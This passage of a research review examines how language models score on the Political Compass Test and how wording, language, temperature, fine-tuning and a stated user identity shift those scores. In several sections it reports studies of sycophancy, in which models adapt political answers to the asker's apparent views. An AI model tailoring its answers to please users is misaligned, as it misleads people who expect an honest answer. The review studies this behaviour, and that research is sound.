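| GPT-4 (both versions) | 0% | Almost none at any strength |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 0% | At least 80.6% valid, more with stronger threats |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 1 answer of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| Zephyr | 0% | Worked best in the mildest version |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, stopped when threatened |
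| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Worked best in the mildest version |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid at every strength |

Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers from the first experiment. In 95 of them the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were plain refusals. In 63 the model gave arguments for both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side without choosing an option.

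They conclude that if a model takes a side only under pressure, we can't learn much about the model from which side it takes. This is convincing for claims about what users see, because a user who gets arguments for both sides doesn't get a left-wing answer. It is less convincing for claims about a hidden tendency. A judge who never discusses politics at work still has views, and pressing her might reveal them. But if it does, her answers shouldn't depend on how she is pressed or how the questions are worded.

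Current models do choose an option when told to. Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2, to reply with a single number, and only 1 of 3,712 replies was unusable. It is less clear whether current models would still decline if they were free to, because these studies seldom let them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues required a number, Sakhawat and colleagues required one of four codes, and Debevc and colleagues mostly read the probabilities of the four options, which leaves no way to decline. Two other results suggest that some models would. Claude refused to fill in Hanna and Hanna's French questionnaire, and in the Washington Post's test of written answers, Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides more often than not.

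### Ten wordings of the same request

For the third experiment, Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the sentence that introduces each proposition, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". They kept everything else the same, including the threat about the lost job. They tested Mistral 7B v0.1 and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the two models that had given the most valid answers.

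The table shows the two wordings that produced the most distant positions for each model.

| Model | Wording | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | asks how it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | asks how it "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | tells it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

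Each model moved a straight-line distance of about 3 points, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the chart that the test's makers published for the 2020 election. The word "perceives" put Mistral at its furthest left and GPT-3.5 at its least left, so no single correction for this word would work for both models.

The reversal on sex outside marriage described earlier was one of many. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models still stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under every wording.

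People's answers depend on wording too, as survey researchers have known since at least the 1970s. Röttger and colleagues think the models' answers are much more unstable, which seems likely. But they didn't give the ten versions to people, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Free text instead of options

In the fourth experiment, the models wrote free text. The ten prompts described situations such as writing a blog post or speaking on a podcast, and each told the model to take a clear stance for or against the proposition. GPT-4 then sorted the texts into agreement, disagreement or neither. Its labels matched those of human readers in 199 of 200 cases.

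On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

Röttger and colleagues describe the free-text answers as more right-leaning and more libertarian. Their percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Economic changes that moved right | Social changes that moved libertarian |
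|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 6 | 11 of 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 of 10 | 9 of 13 |

The economic counts are too small to establish a political shift, and a general tendency to disagree could explain much of the pattern on both axes. A left-leaning model mostly agrees with left-wing propositions, so it moves right when it starts to reject some of them. On the social axis, agreeing with most propositions adds authoritarian points, so more disagreement tends to make a model look more libertarian. In the 200 texts labelled by the human readers, the models disagreed with the proposition 79 percent of the time. By Törnberg and Schimmel's coding, a consistent left-libertarian would disagree with only 36 of the 62 propositions, or 58 percent.

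Free-text answers were somewhat more stable than multiple-choice answers. The number of propositions on which the wording could reverse the answer fell from 23 to 13 for GPT-3.5 and from 14 to 10 for Mistral. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the greater stability may also come from the tendency to disagree, since a model that nearly always disagrees will seldom give opposite answers to the same proposition.

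### Varying everything at once

Röttger and colleagues changed one feature of the procedure at a time. Debevc and colleagues instead changed many together and worked out afterwards how much each contributed. They tested eight open models, four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4 to 32 billion). These features varied from prompt to prompt:

- the language (14 options)
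- an introduction before the question, or none (6 options)
- the wording of the instruction (5 options)
- whether the question or the options came first (2 options)
- the labels on the options, such as capital letters or numbers (4 options)
- the order of the options and of their labels (4 options)

These features can combine in 13,440 ways, and far more when the prompt also assigns a persona. Debevc and colleagues drew 300 combinations for each model and condition with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly, so each language appears about 21 times and each type of label about 75 times. The model answered all 62 propositions under each combination. This is enough to estimate the average effect of each feature, but not every interaction, such as an instruction that affects the answers only in Polish.

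Reversing the options and labels corrects for models that favour a label or a position, like the "A" bias in survey answers. If a model always picks the first option, it strongly disagrees with everything when "strongly disagree" comes first and strongly agrees with everything when "strongly agree" comes first. The two resulting points on the compass lie on opposite sides of the centre, so averaging them gives (0, 0). Reversal doesn't correct for a model that agrees with every proposition wherever the word "agree" appears, because that model is responding to the option's meaning.

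The spread of the resulting coordinates has two sources, which Debevc and colleagues separate with the law of total variance:

$$\text{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

Here $C$ is the coordinate on one axis and $s$ is the prompt. The first term, answer uncertainty, is how much the coordinate would vary if a researcher repeated the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. The second, prompt sensitivity, is how much the average coordinate differs between prompts. Debevc and colleagues then divide prompt sensitivity into the contributions of language, wording and the other features, plus a remainder.

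Language was one of the largest influences, often with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Two randomly chosen languages would then typically differ by $\sqrt{2}$ times as much, or 0.7 to 1.1 points. The wording of the instruction and the order of the options also mattered for all models except the smallest. Storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory had the least effect. Gemma 3 1B hardly reacted to several of the changes, but it also hardly reacted to the propositions, so it had no real position that a prompt could shift.

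These shifts are small compared with those a persona instruction can produce, but large compared with the gaps between many models. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. In Sakhawat and colleagues' main test, by contrast, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were only 0.8 points apart on that axis.

### Writing before choosing

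In most of their tests, Debevc and colleagues read the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options without letting it write anything. A second set of tests, in English only, was closer to a chat. The model first answered in its own words, and the researchers then added a cue such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities of the options.

Compared with the direct method, writing first moved the average position 0.65 points to the left on the economic axis and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction on the social axis. The error margins for both shifts include zero. When the Qwen models also used their thinking mode, which produces a longer chain of reasoning before the answer, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points in the same directions.

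Only 12 prompts per model were the same in both sets of tests, so these numbers are rough. Debevc and colleagues had many more matching prompts for comparing Qwen with and without thinking, although most of these assigned a persona. Thinking moved Qwen's economic score left by 0.33 points (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.56). The social score shifted by −0.20 on average, but Qwen 3 8B moved in the opposite direction from the other three sizes.

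Scores also varied less across prompts when thinking was on. In the typical comparison, the standard deviation across prompts was 44 percent lower on the social axis and 15 percent lower on the economic axis. Thinking may therefore make a PCT score more repeatable as well as change it, but the two modes used different temperatures and length limits, so thinking may not be the only cause.

The option a model chose at the end usually matched what it had written. Among answers that stated a clear position, the two matched in 95 percent of cases overall but in only 75 percent for Gemma 3 1B. The researchers found very few explicit refusals in the texts they searched. Those texts came from one persona, so they can't be used to estimate how often the models would refuse without a persona.

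The leftward shift contrasts with Röttger and colleagues' free-text experiment, in which most economic changes went to the right. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and prompts were different. But they do mean that adding a fixed number of points can't convert a multiple-choice score into a free-text score.

### Why temperature zero can hide uncertainty

Many researchers set the temperature to zero so that the model gives the same answer each time. This can move the variation from one term of the formula to the other without making the result more reliable.

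In an invented example, agreeing with a proposition adds 0.3 points to a model's score and disagreeing subtracts 0.3. The model has a 55 percent probability of agreeing with one wording and a 45 percent probability with another. A researcher uses each wording half the time.

| Temperature | Answer uncertainty | Prompt sensitivity | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0891 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
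| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

At temperature 1, the model's average answer is almost the same under both wordings, and nearly all the variance comes from repeating the question. At temperature 0, the model always agrees under the first wording and always disagrees under the second. Someone who tests only one wording will see the same answer every time and may think the model is certain.

Debevc and colleagues found that total variance in the four largest models they tested stayed roughly the same as they changed the temperature from 0 to 2. Higher temperatures increased answer uncertainty and reduced prompt sensitivity. This shift was strong in Qwen but weak in Gemma. Gemma's answer probabilities were probably already close to 0 or 100 percent, so lowering the temperature changed little.

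Röttger and colleagues used temperature zero, so some of GPT-3.5's reversals between "thoughts" and "view" could come from a small change in probability on propositions where agreeing and disagreeing were almost equally likely. A reversal at temperature zero doesn't show that the model strongly favors one answer under one wording and the opposite answer under the other. Repeating both prompts at temperature 1 would show how close the probabilities were.

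Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that temperature had no significant effect on PCT scores. This is compatible with the finding above, because they compared average scores. In the example above, the average over both wordings is zero at either temperature, and only the source of the variance changes.

### Wording and further training

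Kamal and colleagues tested four small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B) with the ten wordings from Röttger and colleagues, combining each wording with eight token-selection settings. Wording significantly affected the economic score of all four models. Its effect on the social score was significant only for Gemma in a simple comparison of the wordings, but for all four models in a second analysis that included additional versions of each. Most token-selection settings made little difference, except beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and mainly affected Falcon.

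They then trained each model further on eight sets of text and repeated the test, which gave 2,693 completed questionnaires. There was one politically neutral and one political set for each of four tasks (classification, summarization, conversation and question answering). If political content were what shifts the scores, training on the neutral texts should have left them roughly unchanged.

The neutral texts significantly changed a model's score in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political texts did so in 24 of 32. The table gives some of the economic shifts in points.

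| Model and task | Neutral texts | Political texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, summarizing | 4.3 (scientific papers) | 2.4 (political news) |
| Llama 3, answering questions | 3.2 (mathematics) | 0.4 (political questions) |
| Gemma 3, classifying | less than 0.1 (film reviews) | 1.5 (news articles) |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that political and neutral training texts don't lead to different shifts. Scores did change about equally often with both kinds, but the individual sets of text had very different effects, as the table shows, and whether a set was political didn't predict how much influence it had.

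Training Mistral on summaries of scientific papers moved its economic score by 4 points. The training more likely changed how the model answers questionnaires, such as how readily it agrees or how often it uses the "strongly" options, than its view of the economy, but the study didn't test this. Either way, a developer who adapts an open model for an unrelated purpose can't assume that the published PCT score still applies.

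The p-values in the study are probably too small because most of the software settings hardly changed the scores. The 80 questionnaires planned for each version of a model therefore contain little more information than ten, one for each wording. This problem doesn't affect the size of the largest shifts. All four models were small and stored at reduced precision, but a 1-billion-parameter Llama gave broadly similar results at full precision.

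### Is it the language or the translation?

In an early comparison, *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on the 14 language versions the PCT's makers provide. ChatGPT scored in the libertarian-left quarter in 13 languages, including English (−4.13, −5.49), but was slightly right of centre and clearly authoritarian in Persian (0.25, 2.26). Gemini scored in the libertarian-left quarter in all 14, with economic scores from −2.25 in French to −5.88 in English.

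In October 2026, Levy Yeyati and colleagues published a more careful study of five models in three languages. They also used the official translations, sent each proposition separately, and repeated the questionnaire four times at a temperature of 0.5. The table gives the economic and social coordinates.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | (−5.7, −3.9) | (−3.5, −3.2) | (−0.9, +0.3) |
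| GPT-4o | (−5.7, −5.3) | (−5.7, −6.7) | (−6.6, −7.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | (−5.7, −6.1) | (−5.8, −6.7) | (−7.4, −6.9) |
| Qwen-2.5 | (−6.3, −6.0) | (−6.3, −6.4) | (−6.0, −6.7) |
| Mistral Large | (−4.9, −5.3) | (−6.6, −6.6) | (−6.2, −7.4) |

GPT-3.5 moved 4.8 points to the right and 4.2 points towards the authoritarian end when the language changed from English to French, while the newer OpenAI models moved in the opposite direction. For most models the shifts were much smaller. Between English and Spanish, the average shift was 0.8 points on the economic axis and 0.9 on the social axis, which fits the estimates by Debevc and colleagues.

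Language also affected the order of the models. In Spanish and French, four or five of the ten pairs of models on each axis swapped order compared with English. However, the three OpenAI models had almost identical economic scores in English, so almost any change of procedure could have reordered them.

Translating the test changes the questionnaire as well as the language. A Spanish translator of the proposition that good parents sometimes have to spank their children could use *pegar*, which also means to hit, or a milder expression for a smack. That choice could change a model's response, as it could a Spanish parent's, even if the model's attitude to physical punishment were the same in both languages.

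Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked all 62 official Spanish propositions for changes in meaning before looking at the answers, and flagged ten. These accounted for only about a fifth of the total movement between English and Spanish. Leaving them out didn't reverse any of the clearer shifts.

The researchers also made new Spanish and French versions with the translation program DeepL. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 propositions differed from the official text. The shifts measured with the new versions still had correlations of at least 0.94 with the original ones. Of the 13 shifts that were clear enough in the official versions not to depend on a few propositions, 12 remained clear and kept their direction. Errors in the official translations therefore can't explain the overall pattern.

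Rewording the propositions had a larger effect. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used DeepL to translate each version of the questionnaire into German and back, to change the wording while keeping the meaning. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but this difference disappeared with the reworded questionnaires. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 had hardly differed between the two languages on the economic axis, but after the rewording they scored between 1.0 and 1.9 points further left in Spanish.

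The Spanish answers probably look more left-wing mostly because of the English version they are compared with. Rewording the English version moved the economic scores of four models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, which could create a gap even if the Spanish answers stayed the same. This shift was about as large as changing the language often produced. The original and reworded answers came from separate sessions, so part of the difference may have other causes.

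The two studies of official translations both found that GPT-3.5 scored further right in French than in English, but they got opposite results for Spanish. Yuksel and colleagues found that it scored 1.8 points further left in Spanish than in English, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that it scored 2.1 points further right. The studies used different prompts and may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5.

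Other evidence is similarly mixed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues summarize a 2025 study in which Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin tested 15 models in 33 languages. Changing the language spread the models' positions about two and a half times as widely as assigning them a nationality did, but the questionnaires were all machine-translated. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) found very few significant differences between five western European languages. They used statements from voting advice websites and kept only the 6 of 15 models that passed a robustness test. Models that react less to wording probably also react less to translation, so this selection may have made the differences smaller.

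Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated their comparison using another political test, from the website IDRlabs. Language still made a difference, but often for different models than on the first test. Only Mistral Large scored clearly further left economically in Spanish than in English on both tests.

Debevc and colleagues point out that language shifted their personas' positions but usually didn't change where the personas stood relative to one another. A model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian remained closer to that corner than to the opposite one in all 14 languages. The researchers take this to mean that the models don't have a separate political outlook for each language. The shifts also weren't consistently larger in languages with less training text, as Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French or German. These results make translation and small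 differences in answer probabilities more plausible causes of the shifts than national political culture, but they don't rule out culture.

### How the model can explain over 90 percent of the variance

Sakhawat and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about wording. They gave seven models the PCT with the ten wordings from Röttger and colleagues. Differences between the models explained 96.9 percent of the variance in economic scores and 94.8 percent in social scores, while wording explained 0.5 and 0.6 percent.

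These percentages depend on how different the models are from each other. If $B$ is the standard deviation between the models' average scores and $W$ is the typical standard deviation within a model across wordings, the models' share of the variance is

$$\frac{B^2}{B^2 + W^2}$$

The seven models included Grok 4.1 Fast, which had an economic score of +3.0, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored −6.3. Almost any wording effect will look small next to a gap of 9 points between models. The table shows the share for three groups of models, calculated from the published economic scores. The first column uses the average variation across wordings that Sakhawat and colleagues measured. The second uses a rough estimate for the Mistral model that Röttger and colleagues tested, based on the 2.4-point difference between its two most extreme wordings.

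| Models compared | $W = 0.25$ | $W = 0.80$ |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models ($B = 2.89$) | 99% | 93% |
| The same models without Grok ($B = 1.22$) | 96% | 70% |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues' five models in English ($B = 0.45$) | 76% | 24% |

With the same wording effect, differences between models can thus account for 93 percent of the variance or for 24 percent, depending on which models a researcher includes. A share above 90 percent shows that these seven models were easy to tell apart, but not how many points a change of wording moves the result.

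Still, the choice of models explains only part of the result. Even without Grok, the share remains at 96 percent, because the ten wordings had little effect on these models. The standard deviations across wordings were between 0.1 and 0.4 points on both axes. GPT-3.5 and the old Mistral model had moved about 3 points between their most extreme wordings, so newer models may react less to small changes in wording.

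The fixed part of the prompt may also have helped keep the results similar across wordings. Sakhawat and colleagues put each of the ten sentences they tested into the same longer template, which introduced an academic survey, listed the four answer codes and prescribed the output format. The language and the order of the options also stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average position of (−5.3, −5.6) without any of the ten sentences and (−6.3, −6.3) with one of them. Adding a sentence thus seems to have mattered more than which sentence it was, although a model update between the tests could also have caused the difference.

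The 0.5 percent for wording covers only effects that all models share. If a word moves one model left and another right, as "perceives" did with GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the two effects cancel out in this figure and are counted in the unexplained remainder, along with random variation between answers. That remainder was 2.6 percent on the economic axis and 4.6 percent on the social axis, several times the share attributed to wording.

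The studies' results therefore agree more than their conclusions do. A model at (−4.5, −5) can move 3 points in any direction and still be in the libertarian-left quadrant, which is why models have kept that label through most changes of wording and language. The label is more likely to change for models near an axis. Grok 4 had an economic score of −0.4 in Sakhawat and colleagues' main test, so a typical language effect could move it to the economic right.

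## What changes when the model is told who is asking?

Changing the wording or language rarely moved a model out of the libertarian-left quadrant, but Törnberg and Schimmel moved most of their models to the right of centre by adding a single sentence about the asker. They conclude that the left lean in standard tests is partly sycophancy, the tendency of a model to adapt its answers to what the user seems to want.

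### One sentence before the question

The experiment used 587 items: the 500 Pew poll questions with the largest partisan gaps, the 62 PCT propositions and 25 questions from the Pew Political Typology. Six models answered every item under six conditions. One condition was the default prompt, and the other five put an asker cue before the question:

- "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question."
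- "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."
- "I'm a researcher at the Center for American Progress studying policy attitudes." (This is a progressive think tank.)
- The same sentence with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.
- "I'm an AI audit researcher from a university", with a few more words saying that the asker studies how language models answer surveys.

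With the default prompt, 70–77 percent of answers to the poll questions were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. That share rose to 85–93 percent when the models were told a progressive Democrat was asking, and fell to 14–43 percent when they were told it was a conservative Republican. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 changed most in response to the conservative cue, falling to 14–15 percent.

The university researcher cue, which served as a control, changed each model's share by at most 5 percentage points, in no consistent direction, so the models weren't simply reacting to an extra sentence. The think-tank cues had weaker effects than the openly partisan ones, and the Heritage Foundation cue moved the answers more than the Center for American Progress cue did.

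The conservative cue also changed the PCT results. These scores are on Törnberg and Schimmel's own scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right):

| Model | Default prompt | Conservative Republican | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | +0.73 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | +0.50 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | +0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 | 0.62 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick also crossed to the right, leaving only GPT-4o on the left. No model in the table gave consistently conservative answers, however. Right-wing answers to all the political propositions would give a score of at least +0.90, so even DeepSeek-R1 must have given some left-wing answers.

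### The case for an imagined asker

The experiment clearly shows that these models adapt to a stated political identity. Törnberg and Schimmel go further and argue that the model infers who is asking even from the default prompt, because a multiple-choice question about politics suggests a researcher. They argue that it then gives the answer this researcher would like, and they compare this with interviewer effects in surveys of humans. If they are right, a left-wing score partly measures what the model infers about the people testing it.

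To test the idea, they asked each model the 30 most partisan poll questions, first for the letter the asker wanted to hear and then for its own answer. For each question, they called the option whose support among Democrats most exceeded its support among Republicans the Democratic option. The models picked this option as the one the asker wanted in 75 percent of cases under the default prompt, 87 percent with the progressive cue and 19 percent with the conservative cue. By this measure, the default asker resembles the progressive much more than the conservative.

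Their other main argument is that the two partisan cues had unequal effects. Measured by normalized Wasserstein distance, the progressive cue moved the models' answers closer to the Democrats by an average of 0.010, while the conservative cue moved them closer to the Republicans by 0.081, about eight times as much. This could be because the models already answer as if the asker wants left-wing answers, so telling them that she is a progressive changes little.

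Törnberg and Schimmel discuss two other explanations. One is a ceiling effect, in which models that already answer far to the left have little room to move further. They reply that the difference also appears in the closer-to-Democrat shares, which changed by 10 to 17 percentage points in one direction and 28 to 62 in the other.

The other explanation is that the model treats the cue as an instruction to produce conservative content. They reply that the default prompt contains no such instruction, yet models still report that the asker wants a Democratic answer. They add that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right under the conservative cue (correlation 0.80), but they would expect a firmly left-wing model to resist such an instruction. They accept that instruction-following probably explains some of the effect.

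### How unequal are the two effects?

The eightfold difference is based on distances to two different parties. When Törnberg and Schimmel used the distance to the Democrats for both cues, the conservative cue increased it by 0.147 and the progressive cue reduced it by 0.011, a thirteenfold difference.

Neither ratio is stable, because both divide by a number close to zero. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated this part of the experiment three more times. Averaged over all four runs, the progressive cue changed the distance to the Democrats by 0.000, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 moved slightly further from them. The effect of the conservative cue stayed at 0.150.

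The progressive cue did have an effect, since it raised the closer-to-Democrat share of every model. But a move to the left may not reduce the distance to the Democrats, because a single answer can't get closer to a divided party than a certain minimum. To illustrate with the invented parties from the earlier examples, suppose a model answers B by default, A to a progressive and C to a conservative.

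| Answer | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans | Republican distance minus Democratic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (progressive asker) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| B (default) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| C (conservative asker) | 0.45 | 0.27 | −0.18 |

This model moves exactly one step towards each asker. But by Törnberg and Schimmel's measure, it accommodates the conservative by 0.13 and the progressive not at all, so the ratio of the two is infinite. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with changes of 0.27 for the progressive and 0.33 for the conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel have published their data, so anyone could recalculate the real effects this way.

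The closer-to-Democrat share doesn't have this problem, but it can't go above 100 percent. Using the midpoint of each range, the share rose from 73.5 percent to 89 with the progressive cue and fell to 28.5 with the conservative cue. The conservative cue had about three times the effect in percentage points, but the share had only 26.5 points of room to rise and 73.5 to fall. The progressive cue moved it 58 percent of the way to its limit and the conservative cue 61 percent. In log-odds, another common way to account for such limits, the conservative effect is 1.8 times as large. The asymmetry can range from negligible to thirteenfold, depending on the measure.

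A ceiling also explains the asymmetry, without assuming that the model imagines an asker. A model that leans left for some other reason and adapts equally to everyone would show the same pattern. Törnberg and Schimmel write that their correlations are what one would expect from a ceiling, but they use them to argue against a different idea, that models resist conservative cues in particular.

The correlation of 0.80 is weak evidence in any case. With only six models, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The default score is also part of both quantities, because the shift is the difference between the default score and the score with the cue. If all models ended up in roughly the same place under the conservative cue, the ones that started further left would have moved further simply by subtraction. Even if the two scores were unrelated, the default lean and the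 shift would have a correlation of 0.71, provided both scores varied equally between models. (The figure is lower if the default scores vary less.)

### Is the imagined asker left-wing?

Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models describe the person most likely to be asking the default prompt. In 94 percent of 353 descriptions, the models named a researcher, pollster, academic or similar, and in 91 percent they cited the multiple-choice format as the reason. But the average political rating of this person was 3.9, close to the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

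It's hard to see why a nearly neutral researcher would want the Democratic answer three times out of four. The model may predict that the researcher wants the correct answer, and treat the Democratic answer as correct. In that case, its guess about the asker would result from its own lean and couldn't explain it. People also tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. The expected-answer test shows only that the guess and the lean point the same way, not which causes the other.

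The university-researcher control is ambiguous too. Törnberg and Schimmel's theory predicts that telling the model a researcher is asking won't change its answers, because it already answers as if one were. But the answers would also stay the same if they didn't depend on whether a researcher was asking.

A more informative test replaces the researcher with a different asker. Törnberg and Schimmel ran this test in a small additional experiment on the 30 most partisan questions, and it gives the best evidence about the imagined asker. The table shows the average distance to the Democrats for all six models.

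| Asker | Distance to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 0.19 |
| Student doing homework for a civics class | 0.25 |
| Nobody (default prompt) | 0.26 |
| Retiree filling in a survey from the mail | 0.29 |
| Ordinary American answering a survey | 0.29 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.72 |

When the asker was an ordinary American, the answers moved only about 7 percent of the way towards those given to the conservative. If the left lean were mainly the result of tailoring answers to please a researcher, it should have largely disappeared, because ordinary Americans' views would on average lie between those of the two parties. This suggests that such tailoring explains little of the lean, at least on these questions. However, two of the three new cues still mention a survey and might therefore imply a researcher.

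GPT-5 may be an exception. Its distance from the Democrats rose from 0.17 to 0.32 when it was told an ordinary American was asking, which accounts for about two thirds of the average change. But every cue, including the progressive one, moved GPT-5 away from the Democrats, so its default distance may have been unusually low by chance.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT political statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other topics. The answers ChatGPT gave without any information about the user were most similar to those it gave to left-leaning users. This leaves the same question open, because ChatGPT may assume a left-leaning user, or it may lean left until it learns something that changes its answer.

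### Speaking to a conservative or as one

"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the person asking, but a model might treat it as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Users also write prompts like "As an experienced lawyer, check this contract" to give the model a role. If the model reads the cue this way, a large shift in its answers would show that it can play a role, rather than that it tells users what they want to hear.

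Törnberg and Schimmel's reply concerns the default prompt, so it doesn't settle what the model does with the conservative cue. The Heritage Foundation cue is better evidence, because "I'm a researcher" can hardly be read as a role for the model, yet it still moved answers towards the Republicans. The shift was smaller than with the conservative cue, but a think-tank researcher who studies policy attitudes also reveals less about her own views than a self-declared conservative does. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the larger shift came from role-play.

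In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) credit *GermanPartiesQA*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, with distinguishing "I am" prompts, which describe the user, from "You are" prompts, which give the model a persona.

In the largest persona study, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues had seven open models take the PCT as 200,000 invented people, which produced more than 260 million answers. Most descriptions of these people covered things like their jobs and interests. These descriptions alone spread the largest models' results over as much as 49 percent of the compass, compared with 14 to 35 percent for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

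Bernardelle and colleagues then added an explicit political label to the personas. A right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. A left-libertarian label usually had a smaller effect, and it even moved three of the four smallest models right on the economic axis. The asymmetry that Törnberg and Schimmel found thus also appears when the model is playing a role and there is no asker to please.

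The personas that Debevc and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B fit this pattern, since the supporter of laissez-faire moved the model about twice as far as the Marxist did. The model had started on the left, so it had less room to move further left. But lack of room can't explain why most of the models in the study failed to move towards the authoritarian end when told to be an authoritarian leftist, since their default positions were mostly libertarian. Some combinations of views may be harder for models to imitate because they are rarer in the training text.

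A model that plays a Republican also doesn't necessarily answer as Republicans do. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested whether models answer like members of a party or as outsiders imagine those members would. They used questions on which the two differ, such as whether supporters of one's own party would undermine democracy to win. Models given short descriptions of a person mostly failed to reproduce this difference. With interview-style life stories averaging about 2,500 tokens, their answers were as much as 87 percent closer to those of real partisans in Wasserstein distance. A one-line cue such as Törnberg and Schimmel's could likewise produce a stereotype of what conservatives want to hear.

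### Separating the asker, the opinion and the role

Fu and colleagues varied three things that are easily confused: the user's political identity, an opinion the user states, and a persona for the model. They asked 13 models to write comments of up to 200 words on short news items. Three models, two of them from the 13, then scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

All 13 models shifted towards the user's supposed politics when given only a description of a political group the user belonged to, but the size of the shift varied a lot. The table shows the gap between each model's rightward shift for right-wing users and its leftward shift for left-wing users.

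| Model | User's identity only | User's opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative number means that Kimi-K2.5 moved away from the opinion the user had stated. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, the model moved 6.9 points to the right, in line with the label instead of the opinion. Across all 13 models, those that reacted more to the user's identity tended to react less to the user's opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). An experiment like Törnberg and Schimmel's, which tests only identity, would therefore underestimate sycophancy in some models and overestimate it in others.

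Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a persona of their own. The persona strongly influenced where a model's comments stood politically, but it explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far the user could move them. This suggests that playing a role and adapting to a user are largely separate effects, which add up when both are present. We can't tell from this result whether a sentence beginning "As a conservative Republican" makes a model play a role or adapt to the user.

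The absolute size of the identity effect is somewhat uncertain. The prompt told the model that it was writing for a user with the described background, which may have led it to tailor the comment. The panel's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on 100 responses with both an identity and an opinion).

### Does the asymmetry appear elsewhere?

Nobody seems to have repeated Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment exactly, but three studies from September and October 2026 are similar enough to test parts of it.

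In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put short biographies before questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. A typical biography gives the user's race, sex, age and education and ends with "and am liberal" or "and am conservative", which a model is much less likely to mistake for a role it should play. The user's politics affected the answers far more than any other trait. In the eight models with enough usable answers, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.61) and GPT-6 Luna (0.68) had the smallest gaps, so newer commercial models still adapt to the user, though less than the open models in the study.

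In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their opinions over several turns of small talk and then asked the model for its own view. GPT-5.5's average answer on whether abortion should be legal, on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (always), was 6.79 when it had no information about the user, 8.40 with strong liberals, and 4.82 with strong conservatives.

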